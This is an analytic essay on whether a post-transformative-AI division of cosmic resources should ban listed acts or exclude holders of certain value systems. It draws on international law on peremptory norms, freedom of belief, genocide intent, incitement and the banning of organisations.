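# Forbidding acts or excluding value systems in a settlement of the long-term future

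## What it means to forbid acts rather than value systems

Suppose groups with very different beliefs are dividing up the planets and stars that humanity could one day reach, and nearly all of them want a future without slavery. They could agree that no one may hold slaves, or that no one who believes slavery is right may receive a share. Someone who believes slavery is right but never owns anyone would keep a share under the first rule and lose it under the second. The reverse is true of someone who condemns slavery but holds slaves.

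Lawyers and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether law should regulate beliefs or only conduct. The same question arises for a settlement, which here means an agreed and lasting division of resources and authority among parties with different value systems once transformative AI exists. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A share of the future is whatever a settlement assigns to a party for the long run, such as resources, territory or influence. A value system is a doctrine, ideology, religion or simply a set of preferences about what is worth pursuing. Its adherents are the people, groups or other agents that hold it, and an AI system could be one.

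An act-based rule, such as the rule against holding slaves, forbids listed acts and admits every party that refrains from them, whatever that party believes. A value-based exclusion, such as the rule against believers in slavery, denies a party a share because of its value system, whether or not the party has done anything forbidden. A settlement's floor is the short list of prohibitions that every party must respect. A current example is the code proposed in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. The code requires parties to respect property rights and forbids them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Beyond that, the inhabitants of each star system would govern themselves as they wished.

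### Why the question arises after transformative AI

Part of the answer is how much there is to divide. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* mentions a billionfold increase in energy over the sunlight that reaches Earth, and says that almost all the resources anyone will ever use are outside the solar system. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the people who make society's decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. People that rich would give up little by being generous. In one of that essay's examples, most people hold ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, and each side gets nearly the best future it can imagine.

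The same abundance lets people who hold a cruel doctrine practise it across a galaxy. It may also bring out disagreements that scarcity now hides. Forethought points out that people with opposed moral theories agree today largely because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, and because anyone who voices strange moral views risks disapproval and loses trading partners. The improvements that everyone wants eventually run out, and a group that owns its own star systems and needs little from outside has less reason to care about others' disapproval.

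Control is limited today because states can invade, blockade or sanction one another, and because rulers die. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how both limits could weaken. If star systems turn out to be far easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds them at the start could hold them indefinitely. A government could also build an AI whose goal is to enforce a given constitution, put the police and the army under it, store copies in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted from that goal. Rulers who copied their minds into computers would no longer lose power through natural death.

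Distance makes it harder to enforce a ban on acts by punishing violations afterward. News that somebody has conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach the nearest other galaxies, so Forethought wants every departing probe to carry a superintelligent AI that prevents violations on the spot. An act-based rule can therefore work by prevention, though this requires heavy surveillance at such a scale. Forethought concedes that sending out these AIs would itself permanently fix the code they enforce. A code that is too broad could close off moral progress, and bad actors will find loopholes in one that is too thin.

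A parliament can repeal a bad law, but a settlement of the long-term future might be impossible to revise. It could then permanently shut out a harmless people or give a galaxy to a party that fills it with victims. How permanent a division would be is open to dispute. *On Owning Galaxies* is scathing about the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence at all. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* accepts the assumption for argument's sake but objects to allocating everything at once. It suggests allocating the first thousand light-years now and leaving each further shell to a later contest or civic process. After a single, final division, force would be the only way to punish a party that broke act-based rules. With staged allocation, a party that expected another round would also have something to lose by breaking the rules in this one.

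This disagreement has already come up in discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario in which the AI Futures Project describes how it would like the arrival of superintelligence to go. One reader doubted that it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the scenario has rules against slavery and torture, and that a right to leave could be added. The first reader answered that such rules are vague and far from sufficient, and that even if they held, those regions would fall enormously short of what they might otherwise have become.

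That answer contains two complaints. One is that fanatics will do terrible things, which a floor might prevent. The other is that they will waste their galaxies on something worthless, which no act-based rule addresses because nobody counts that as a crime. People who want to exclude a value system should say which complaint they are making. The defender of the scenario replied to both that the likely alternative is an all-out war of persuasion for the whole future, and that agreements to live and let live have done better than most other arrangements since the wars of religion.

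### The model in international law

International law already has a floor of sorts in its peremptory norms (in Latin, *jus cogens*). Article 53 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises as allowing no derogation (agreed exception). Only a later norm of the same character can modify it. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm when it is concluded is void.

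Under Article 44, the whole treaty is void, including its harmless clauses. If two states agreed to trade slaves and included a clause on fisheries, the fisheries clause would be void too. This matters for a settlement because it means some prohibitions cannot be bargained away, whatever one party offers and however willingly the other accepts.

Peremptory norms also bind those who never signed anything. Under Article 34, an ordinary treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, whereas the International Law Commission (2022), the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, describes peremptory norms as universally applicable and superior to other rules. A lasting settlement would need similarly binding norms, since most of those living under it would be descendants or newly built minds who took no part in the deal. The Commission's list of peremptory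 norms is non-exhaustive, according to its summary, *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)*.

The Commission also holds that these norms "reflect and protect fundamental values of the international community". A floor is therefore not neutral among value systems, because the list of forbidden acts depends on somebody's values. It is still tolerant, because people can comply without sharing those values or pretending to.

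### Where a rule can bite

A rule against slavery can apply at any stage between privately believing that slavery is right and holding a slave. It can apply to belief, so that holding the conviction is enough to lose a share. It can apply to advocacy, when the believer preaches, publishes or campaigns to change the floor. It can apply to organisation, when believers found a party or a church, raise money, or apply for a star system together. Or it can apply only to the act, when someone holds a slave. The boundary of the act is unclear, since most legal systems also punish attempts, and a person who has built the pens and hired the guards has done more than organise.

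Pure value-based exclusion is at the belief end of this line and a pure act-based rule is at the other. Many states fall somewhere in between, banning some speech or some parties while leaving opinions alone. The choice is where along the line to intervene. A rule that intervenes early may prevent harm that a later one would only punish, but it also restricts many people who would never have hurt anyone and gives whoever applies it a great deal of power over everybody else.

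Rules about belief have also had a practical weakness: rulers cannot see what people believe, so they test for outward signs. Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity, one of the historical purges that Forethought recounts, outlawed the Catholic Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services. Someone who attended those services but remained Catholic in private could pass the test. Advanced AI might remove this weakness. A digital mind's beliefs and preferences are in its code or neural weights, and Forethought expects that with enough understanding people could read and alter them precisely. A settlement could then apply a working belief test to at least some adherents. Whether it should is a separate question, which could no longer be settled by saying that such a test is impossible.

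Self-modification also affects how well beliefs predict conduct. Tolerant societies often count on zealots mellowing or their children losing interest. But Forethought raises the possibility that a believer could choose to hold a belief that no evidence could change, and that groups could design their successors to agree with them. The doctrine such parties hold today is a good guide to their conduct in a million years. Other parties' beliefs predict much less, since Forethought expects colonies to drift slowly away from the civilisations that founded them, and among billions of galaxies some will go wrong whatever their founders believed. A rule about acts would still apply in those cases, which a test of belief at the moment of division would miss.

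Designed successors also fit poorly into the four-point scheme. A group that builds a billion minds already devoted to its creed has not had to persuade them, and it is hard to say whether building them counts as advocacy, organisation or an act against those minds. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the reader who defended the scenario's floor thought a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define than rules against slavery and torture.

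### Permits, requires, consists in

How much an act-based rule requires of a party depends on how the party's doctrine relates to the forbidden act. This section distinguishes three such relations. Their labels are new and are not established terms in law or philosophy.

A doctrine permits the act if it allows the act without requiring it, like a creed under which slavery is acceptable but nobody is obliged to own slaves. It requires the act if followers must carry it out, like a faith whose followers must kill anyone who leaves. It consists in the act if its goal is the act itself or the victims' suffering, as when a ruler wants his enemies in torment for the pleasure of watching.

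If a doctrine permits an act but doesn't require it, a ban on the act seems easy for adherents to accept, because they give up an option and keep everything valuable under their doctrine. In the case of slavery, the option may also be worth little after transformative AI, because machines would do the work that slaves once did, though some people might still want slaves for status.

An adherent whose doctrine requires a forbidden act can obey the rule only by disobeying the doctrine. How much the adherent loses depends on how central that command is to the doctrine. A faith that also values worship, family and learning could still pursue them across a galaxy, and may decide that the settlement is worth committing a sin. Doctrines can also change. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining religious practice until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US federal government,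 announced a revelation against it; most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, as Forethought notes. But plural marriage is very different from killing apostates, and the Church was within the government's reach. A faith with its own defended star system would not face such pressure.

If a value system consists of the forbidden act, admitting its followers to the settlement may mean little. A ruler who wants only to torment others has no use for his share once torment is banned. He is roughly where value-based exclusion would have put him, except that he now holds territory. Only fear of the guardian gives him reason to keep the agreement, and he has every reason to look for victims whom the rule does not count. The definitions of the banned acts leave him room to do so. Forethought imagines digital beings designed to enjoy their servitude, which might still be wrong and which a ban on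 slavery might not cover. A ban on torture requires a definition of a bad experience, which the AI Futures Project lists as an unsolved problem.

Any such verdict should be tentative, because hardly anyone has only one goal. Real tyrants have also wanted palaces, flattery and a long life, and a floor would still allow all of these. But these other goals might matter less to someone with great wealth. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share on preferences that are quickly satisfied, so Forethought expects most cosmic resources to go to the preferences that are slowest to be satisfied. That argument is about altruistic preferences, but it doesn't depend on their being kind. A ruler with a mild but unlimited taste for cruelty might devote few resources to it today, but most of a galaxy once he owned one and had all the palaces he could use. His doctrine could seem only to permit cruelty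 at one level of wealth and to consist in it at a higher one.

Several kinds of evidence bear on where to draw the line, but none comes from a world like the one in question. Treaties, statutes and judgments show which limits states have managed to write down, though always in the presence of courts, police or rival states. Historical cases show whether doctrines gave way under pressure, but the number of cases is limited, and none of the parties had territory that was impossible to invade. Surveys and field studies measure what living people tolerate and why some of them leave violent groups, but the findings may not carry over to minds that can make their own beliefs permanent. Philosophical argument can expose an unnoticed inconsistency or drawback, but it does not predict behaviour. Bargaining models give exact answers, but their reliability depends on the preferences their builders assume.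 Nobody has yet tried any of the proposals for the long-term future.

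## What peremptory norms prohibit and what they leave alone

The International Law Commission attached a list of eight peremptory norms to its 2022 conclusions. Six prohibit aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, and racial discrimination and apartheid, which the list treats as one entry. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which govern conduct in war, and the right of self-determination, under which a people chooses its own political status.

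Most of these norms forbid conduct, though humanitarian law also requires some, such as caring for the wounded. Apartheid is a system of rule made up of many laws and official acts, so the norm against it excludes a whole way of organising a society. A party may still believe in racial hierarchy, but it may not set up a state based on that belief. Self-determination is a right of peoples, and it may even count against exclusion based on values, since a people given no territory because of its creed could appeal to it.

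The list omits much that people might want in a floor, including bans on dictatorship as such and on discrimination by sex or religion. Under the faith whose followers must kill anyone who leaves, a single killing would not clearly breach any of the eight norms, though a widespread or systematic campaign of killings would be a crime against humanity.

The list is not exhaustive, so leaving an act out does not prove that it is allowed. The Commission omitted the bans on piracy and on massive pollution of the air or seas, though it had referred to both as peremptory in earlier work. It also did not define the norms it included, and its wording has changed. In 1966 it referred to the trade in slaves, and in 2001 to slavery and the slave trade. A floor that copied the 1966 phrase would forbid trading slaves but might not forbid owning them.

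Under the Commission's own test, a norm is peremptory only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts that it allows no derogation. Marco Vöhringer, in Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2021), objected that the Commission had never applied this test to the norms in its draft list and had taken them from its own earlier reports. His example was the basic rules of humanitarian law. The Commission had earlier called them peremptory based on statements by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, and had offered no evidence of what states themselves accepted. He wanted the Commission either to drop the list or to test a few norms properly.

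The Commission did neither. It concedes in its final commentary that it did not apply its method, saying that a rigorous study of each norm lay outside its task. The objection does not show that any of the eight norms would fail if the method were applied, and the Court has said that the ban on genocide is "assuredly" peremptory. But it does mean that the annex records expert opinion, with less evidence for some entries than others. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly postponed its consideration of the conclusions to a later session.

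The Commission attaches consequences to these norms only for what a state does or undertakes to do, not for merely approving of a forbidden act. A state that breaches one of the norms cannot plead necessity or any other excuse. If the breach is gross or systematic, other states must cooperate by lawful means to end it and may not recognise the resulting situation as lawful.

### A state's doctrine in the Nicaragua judgment

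In July 1979 an armed movement, the Sandinista National Liberation Front, brought down President Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua. The United States at first sent the new government aid, but ended it in April 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It went on to support the contras, armed groups fighting the Sandinistas, and in early 1984 it had Nicaraguan ports mined. Nicaragua sued that year. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point and took no further part in the case.

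One reason the US Congress gave in July 1985 for supporting the contras was that Nicaragua had taken "significant steps towards establishing a totalitarian Communist dictatorship". In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice therefore considered whether this, if true, could justify what the United States had done. The Court held in paragraph 263 that "adherence by a State to any particular doctrine" does not violate customary international law, the unwritten law that arises from what states do and accept as binding. To hold otherwise, it reasoned, would make nonsense of state sovereignty, on which the whole of international law rests, and of each state's freedom to choose its political, social, economic and cultural system. The Court refused to contemplate a new right to intervene against a state because of its ideology.

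The passage is weaker support for an act-based settlement than it first appears. It concerns customary law and does not discuss peremptory norms. The judges were also addressing a legal right of "ideological intervention" that the United States had never claimed, having relied instead on collective self-defence. The protection comes from sovereignty, which a church, a company or an AI system does not have.

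The International Court of Justice also rejected a specific thing, the United States' attempt to justify force and intervention. It did not say that states must trade with a country whose ideology they dislike. It observed that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it, and it described economic aid as largely voluntary. The 1985 trade embargo was unlawful because of a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Whether the ruling counts against value-based exclusion therefore depends on whether a share of the future is more like a country's own territory or more like aid. Taking territory away because of a doctrine is close to what the Court condemned, but withholding aid is not.

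States may also give up some of this freedom by agreement. The Court found nothing to prevent a state from binding itself to hold free elections, though in its view Nicaragua had made only a political pledge. A settlement could therefore include a clause about forms of government, and a party that broke it would be responsible for the breach. The Court said, however, that breaching such a commitment could not justify the use of force.

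Under the judgment, Nicaragua still could not violate human rights "with impunity", but the remedy lay with the monitoring bodies that human rights treaties provide. The Court had only to decide whether a state's doctrine could excuse an attack on it, not which peoples deserve toleration as equals, a question John Rawls and other philosophers have asked. The Court also remarked that a principle of ideological intervention would have a "discretionary" definition. The same is true of any rule that excludes value systems, because somebody would have to decide which ones to exclude.

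### Inner belief and its manifestation

For individuals, the main text is Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a 1966 treaty with more than 170 member states. It separates having a religion or belief from manifesting it through worship, observance, practice and teaching. States may limit manifestation by law where necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or the fundamental rights and freedoms of others. The article allows no such limits on having a religion or belief, and it forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt one.

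The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained the distinction in its General Comment 22 of 1993. It says the Covenant allows no limits on freedom of thought and conscience, and that nobody may force a person to reveal their beliefs. The protection covers atheists as well as believers. The Committee's comments do not bind states in the way the treaty does, but courts give them considerable weight.

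Article 18 puts belief itself beyond regulation. States may regulate everything further along the previous section's line from belief to act if they have a good enough reason. Someone who believes that apostates deserve death may keep that belief, but the state may punish him for killing one, even if his religion commands it. Article 18 also protects the apostate, since the Committee reads it as including the right to replace one religion with another.

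The Committee treats penalties for belief as coercion, along with policies that have the same intention or effect, such as restricting access to education, medical care or employment. A settlement that gave a galaxy only to those who renounced a doctrine would do much the same by withholding a larger benefit. If advanced AI made it possible to read beliefs directly, compulsory reading would violate the article as the Committee understands it, even if no one were excluded as a result. Whether "no one" in a 1966 treaty includes a digital mind is an open question.

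The Committee also says that when states set limits based on morals, the principles behind those limits must not derive exclusively from a single tradition. A floor drafted by one religion or one school of moral philosophy would have difficulty meeting this standard.

The Commission's annex does not include freedom of belief, however. States may not suspend Article 18 even in a public emergency, but that does not automatically make it a peremptory norm. A settlement could include all eight entries and still deny people a share because of their beliefs. To prevent that, its drafters would have to add something like Article 18.

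### Clauses against the abuse of rights

Human rights treaties also address people who would use their freedoms to abolish everyone else's. Under Article 5 of the ICCPR and the almost identically worded Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), neither treaty gives any state, group or person a right "to engage in any activity or perform any act" aimed at destroying the rights it recognises. Holding an opinion is neither an activity nor an act in the ordinary sense, so these articles do not apply to inner belief, even the belief that nobody should have rights.

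The clauses stop people from invoking the treaty to protect what they are doing, but they do not create an offence. The European Court of Human Rights read Article 17 of its Convention this way in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), which concerned a man whom Ireland had detained without trial as a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army. The government argued that Article 17 deprived him of the Convention's protection. The judges disagreed because he was not using the Convention to justify attacks on others' rights, and they held that the article could not take away his rights to liberty and a fair trial. He still lost, because Ireland had validly suspended some rights in an emergency.

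The clause depends more on a person's aim than most criminal law does. Printing a newspaper or renting a hall is innocent in itself, and only its aim could bring it under the clause. The less activity the clause requires, the more a court has to rely on what it thinks the person wants, and the closer the rule comes to a rule about beliefs. The next section covers how far states have gone in that direction, with bans on incitement and on whole organisations.

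### Intent in the definition of genocide

Genocide is a harder case for the act-based approach because the perpetrator's aim is part of the crime. The Genocide Convention (1948) lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. Each counts as genocide only when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such.

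Genocide requires both the act and the intent. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015) the Court found that both sides had committed serious crimes, including killings, but dismissed both claims of genocide because neither state had proved the intent. A government that wants a people to disappear but does nothing about it has not committed genocide. Conspiracy, attempt, and direct and public incitement are also punishable under the Convention, even before anyone is killed, but each still requires someone to agree, try or speak.

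The International Court of Justice held a state responsible for committing genocide for the first time in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). On 19 November 2026, it ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the massacres, rape and arson that began in August 2017 drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh.

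The judgment examines the acts and the intent separately. According to the law firm Aceris Law in *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court accepted killings, serious harm and measures to prevent births as qualifying acts, but the claim about destructive conditions of life failed. Forced displacement did not itself count as one of the five acts, though the suffering it caused could. Destroying a group's cultural heritage would not be enough alone.

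The Court treated hatred of the Rohingya as evidence of intent. Myanmar's military had run a coordinated Facebook network that portrayed them as a threat, and the Court considered this alongside decades of discrimination, the selective destruction of villages and the attacks on children. It concluded that the evidence as a whole could reasonably be explained only by an intent to destroy a substantial part of the group. It rejected the separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to genocide, so the propaganda helped to prove the intent behind the killings but was not itself a breach.

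Myanmar had argued that it was fighting insurgents, who had indeed attacked its security posts. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports the Court's answer that genocidal intent can coexist with other aims, so a military objective does not rule it out. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the six dissenters thought that the majority had failed to exclude reasonable alternatives and had weakened the standard of proof by piling up contextual material. Their objection matters beyond this case because two armies could carry out identical killings, and only the one with a record of hate speech might be guilty of genocide. Giving more weight to such a record makes a state's legal position depend more on its attitudes.

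Even so, the norm does not ban belief. Without the killings and other listed acts, the Facebook posts could not have supported a finding of genocide, and a convinced racist who harms nobody is not guilty of it. Intent also differs from doctrine and motive. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained in the case of Goran Jelisić (2001) that a person may take part for money or power and still intend to destroy the group. Such a person could be guilty without holding any racial theory.

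### How much of a floor needs aims

The prohibition of genocide depends on the perpetrator's aim more than most of the other listed norms do. The Commission did not define any of these norms, but each has a widely used definition elsewhere.

| Norm | Source of the definition | Part played by aims |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | UN General Assembly resolution, 1974 | None needed: no political, economic or military consideration justifies it |
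| Slavery | Slavery Convention, 1926 | None needed: it is enough to exercise an owner's powers over a person |
| Racial discrimination | Convention on racial discrimination, 1965 | Either a discriminatory purpose or a discriminatory effect is enough |
| Crimes against humanity | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, 1998 | For most of the listed acts, knowledge of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians is enough |
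| Apartheid | Apartheid Convention, 1973 | The purpose must be to establish and maintain one racial group's domination over another |
| Torture | Convention against Torture, 1984 | The pain must serve a purpose such as obtaining a confession, punishing or intimidating |
| Genocide | Genocide Convention, 1948 | There must be intent to destroy a group |

A settlement could therefore forbid slavery, conquest and mass killing without asking what anyone hoped to achieve by them. Some acts can't be defined by the physical event alone, since a surgeon also causes pain, but the patient's consent often distinguishes surgery from torture just as well as the surgeon's purpose does.

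Where a definition does include an aim, the prohibition is narrower, which leaves gaps that matter more after transformative AI. The ruler in the previous section who torments people purely for pleasure is not pursuing any of the purposes that the torture convention names. The words "such purposes as" leave courts room to include him, but a floor should not depend on how courts read them. The definition also requires the involvement of a public official or someone acting in an official capacity, so it might not cover a private owner of a star system. An agent that dismantled an inhabited planet for its metal, with no interest in who lived there, would lack the intent that genocide requires, though the ban on crimes against humanity might still cover the act.

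Aims are also hard to prove in time. The Court requires "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, and before the Myanmar ruling Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the Court's tests as designed to make such findings rare. The ruling came nine years after the killings. The Convention also imposes a duty to prevent genocide, which arises earlier, once a state knows or should know of a serious risk, and a government's doctrine can be evidence of that risk. But the Court held in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia that states may use only lawful means to prevent genocide, and that they breach the duty only if genocide occurs. A guardian that had to prove intent before it stopped a massacre would usually be too late. It would do better to enforce a rule against mass killing whatever the purpose, and to consider intent only when judging how grave the crime was.

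### Whose minimum it is

These texts are good evidence of what governments with opposed ideologies have been able to accept as a minimum. The Commission's drafting committee added the words "and representative" to the test for a peremptory norm so that a large majority from a few regions or legal systems would not be enough. A state can sometimes exempt itself from an ordinary customary rule by objecting from the beginning, but not from a peremptory norm.

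Governments' agreement on this minimum does not show that it is right. For centuries they accepted slavery and conquest as lawful, and they may have left their own treatment of dissidents largely off the list because they did not want to be constrained. The International Law Commission debated whether to keep its reference to the "fundamental values" of the international community, and some members wanted to delete the whole conclusion containing it. The reference survived, but it takes moral argument to show whether those values are sound.

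Under the Commission's test, these norms also depend on acceptance by states, and the positions of other actors may only provide context. A settlement might include churches, companies and AI systems as full parties, and the norms' definitions fit such parties badly. The Genocide Convention protects religious groups but not political ones, so wiping out the adherents of a secular ideology would not be genocide unless they also formed a protected group. A population of digital minds that share a design may not be a national, ethnical, racial or religious group.

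Nicaragua's government already controlled the country when the Court ruled that the government's doctrine broke no law. The parties to a settlement would still be deciding who controls which territory, and self-determination is the only norm in the annex that deals with that.

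## Laws that reach advocacy, organisations and political aims

In 1948 the United States proposed dropping direct and public incitement from the acts punishable under Article III of the Genocide Convention. Delegates rejected the proposal by 27 votes to 16, and many of them said the Convention could not prevent genocide if incitement became punishable only after the killing had begun.

The delegates would not punish hate propaganda in general, however. An early draft by UN experts covered propaganda that tended to promote genocide or to make it seem necessary or excusable, but the next draft left this out. The Soviet Union twice proposed a ban on hate propaganda and lost both times. Delegates from Greece, India, Uruguay and elsewhere thought incitement to hatred was outside the scope of a treaty on genocide.

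That choice mattered after the 1994 genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi, when the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a UN court, tried three men from the media. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had founded the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. According to the ICTR's *Appeal Summary*, the trial judges sentenced all three to life in 2003 but reduced Barayagwiza's term to 35 years because the authorities had violated his rights. The main criticism of the trial judgment was that it blurred the distinction between hate speech and international crimes. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, made that argument to the Appeals Chamber in *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*.

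The Appeals Chamber restored the distinction in 2007. The IRMCT's *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, a digest from the court that took over the tribunal's work, reproduces the main passages. Incitement must be a direct appeal to commit one of the genocidal acts, and "a mere vague or indirect suggestion" is not enough. Hate speech may precede or accompany such an appeal, but a court may not convict anyone of incitement for hate speech that does not directly call for genocide.

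Coded speech could count as incitement, because the judges asked how the intended audience would have understood the words, given Rwandan culture and the Kinyarwanda language. If a speech was ambiguous in that context, it was not incitement. The judges also faulted the trial court for not clearly identifying which broadcasts were criminal. They upheld the incitement convictions of Nahimana and Ngeze and overturned Barayagwiza's.

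Incitement to genocide is a crime because such speech is dangerous, but prosecutors need not prove that the words caused a killing or even made one likely. The court examines what the speaker called for and whether the speaker intended genocide. Instigation, a separate form of responsibility, requires a substantial contribution to a crime that took place.

Under a rule like this, members of a faith that commands death for apostates could go on teaching the commandment, but they could not stand outside an apostate's house and tell a crowd to carry it out. A settlement would need to write that rule itself, because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court punishes unsuccessful incitement only for genocide. For other crimes, it punishes urging someone on only if the crime occurs or someone attempts it.

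The Appeals Chamber also held that hate speech could contribute to persecution, a crime against humanity, when it accompanied a widespread attack on civilians. It left open whether hate speech without any call to violence could amount to persecution by itself. Judge Theodor Meron dissented on this point because he thought mere hate speech should never be the basis of a criminal conviction.

### The duty to ban racist ideas and organisations

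The 1965 convention on racial discrimination goes further than the Genocide Convention. Article 4 requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", whether or not the speaker calls for violence. States must also outlaw organisations that promote and incite racial discrimination, and make participation in them an offence. A state that applied this fully could prosecute someone for joining a club that spreads a theory of racial superiority.

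Article 4 adds that states must do this with "due regard" to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and in the convention, which include free expression and association. Governments disagree about how far this phrase limits their duties. When the United States ratified the convention in 1994, it refused any obligation to restrict speech or association that its constitution protects. Japan accepted the duties to punish ideas and ban organisations only as far as they are compatible with its constitutional freedoms. The United Kingdom declared that it would pass further laws only where it considered them necessary.

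In 1993 the committee of experts that monitors the convention said that Article 4's ban on spreading racist ideas was compatible with freedom of expression and that the article's duties were mandatory. By 2013 its advice was more cautious, and it recommended that states reserve criminal penalties for serious cases and deal with the rest by other means.

A law against spreading an idea can also be used to convict people who repeat the idea in order to expose it. Jens Olaf Jersild, a television journalist, broadcast an interview in which members of a racist youth group made abusive remarks, and a Danish court convicted him of helping to spread them. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, though it did not protect the young men's remarks.

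States have agreed much more on forbidding acts than on forbidding their advocacy. The ban on racial discrimination is a peremptory norm, but several democracies that accept it refused to take on the full duty to suppress the ideas behind discrimination. The drafters of a floor could expect the same difficulty with advocacy, even among parties who all condemn the act.

### Criminal organisations at Nuremberg

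Hundreds of thousands of people had helped to commit Nazi crimes, too many for prosecutors to prove every case from the beginning. The Allies therefore included Article 9 in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis. It allowed the judges to declare an organisation criminal during the trial of one of its members. National courts could then try other members for belonging to it, and those members could not dispute that it was criminal. A later Allied law made death a possible penalty for membership.

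The judges were wary of this power. They compared a criminal organisation to a conspiracy, in that it had to be a group bound together for a common purpose and formed or used to commit the crimes listed in the charter. Membership alone was not enough to bring someone under the declarations, which did not cover people who knew nothing of the criminal purposes or acts, or people whom the state had drafted into membership, unless they had personally taken part in the crimes. The declarations also excluded anyone who had left before the war began on 1 September 1939.

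Prosecutors sought declarations against six bodies and obtained three.

| Body | Declared criminal? | The judges' main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SS | Yes | Its members ran concentration camps and took part in extermination and slave labour |
| Gestapo and SD (secret police and party intelligence service) | Yes | They persecuted and killed Jews and mistreated prisoners |
| Leadership Corps of the Nazi Party | Yes, down to the leaders of local groups | Its officials helped to persecute Jews and run the slave labour programme |
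| SA (the party's brown-shirted street fighters) | No | After a purge in 1934 it was unimportant, and its members did not generally take part in the crimes or know of them |
| Reich Cabinet | No | It had stopped acting as a body, and prosecutors could try its few members individually |
| General Staff and High Command | No | These officers did not form an organisation in the charter's sense, and prosecutors could try them individually |

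The Nuremberg judges declared the SS a criminal organisation but not the SA, whose men had fought for the Nazi movement in the streets and held much the same beliefs as the SS. If the judges had based their ruling on doctrine, they would have had to treat the two organisations alike. They also left out millions of ordinary party members, whose cases were handled separately through denazification.

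Defence lawyers objected that guilt is personal and that the charge of group criminality was new. The judges agreed that guilt is personal and met this objection by requiring knowledge and voluntary membership. They did not accept novelty as a reason to refuse a declaration. The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, thought they had been too lenient and would also have condemned the Cabinet and the General Staff.

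A settlement could use a similar rule against a company or church that commits floor crimes, by taking shares only from those who knowingly stay in it. The rule would require evidence of crimes, which the Nuremberg judges had in abundance after Germany's defeat but which would not exist when parties first divided up the stars. The condition of voluntary membership would also be difficult to apply to minds built to serve an organisation, because they may never have wanted to leave but did not choose to join.

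### Refah and the right to act early

The Welfare Party (Refah Partisi) was a Turkish Islamist party led by Necmettin Erbakan, who became prime minister of a coalition government in June 1996. In May 1997, when the party was the largest in parliament, a state prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to dissolve it as a "centre" of activities against secularism, the separation of religion from the state.

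Turkish law then required members of a party to have criminal convictions before the court could treat the party as such a centre. This condition was difficult to meet because Parliament had already repealed the main law that made anti-secular activity a crime. The Constitutional Court struck down the condition on 9 January 1998 and dissolved Refah a week later. The state took the party's assets, and Erbakan and other leading figures lost their seats and were barred from leading roles in politics for five years.

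The European Court of Human Rights upheld the dissolution of Turkey's Welfare Party in 2001 by four votes to three. Its seventeen-judge Grand Chamber then upheld it unanimously in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Under the judgment, a party may campaign to change even a country's constitution if its means are legal and democratic and the change is compatible with basic democratic principles. A party may therefore lose protection because of its aims, even if it pursues them peacefully.

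If national courts have established the danger, a state may "reasonably forestall the execution of such a policy" before the party takes power and begins to carry it out. The Court reasoned that states have a duty to protect people's rights from private groups as well as from officials. It also said that parties with anti-democratic aims had concealed them until they were in power, so judges could consider leaders' actions and statements as well as the official programme.

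The Court requires judges in such cases to ask whether there is plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' and members' words and acts are attributable to the party, and whether these give a clear picture of an undemocratic society that the party advocates.

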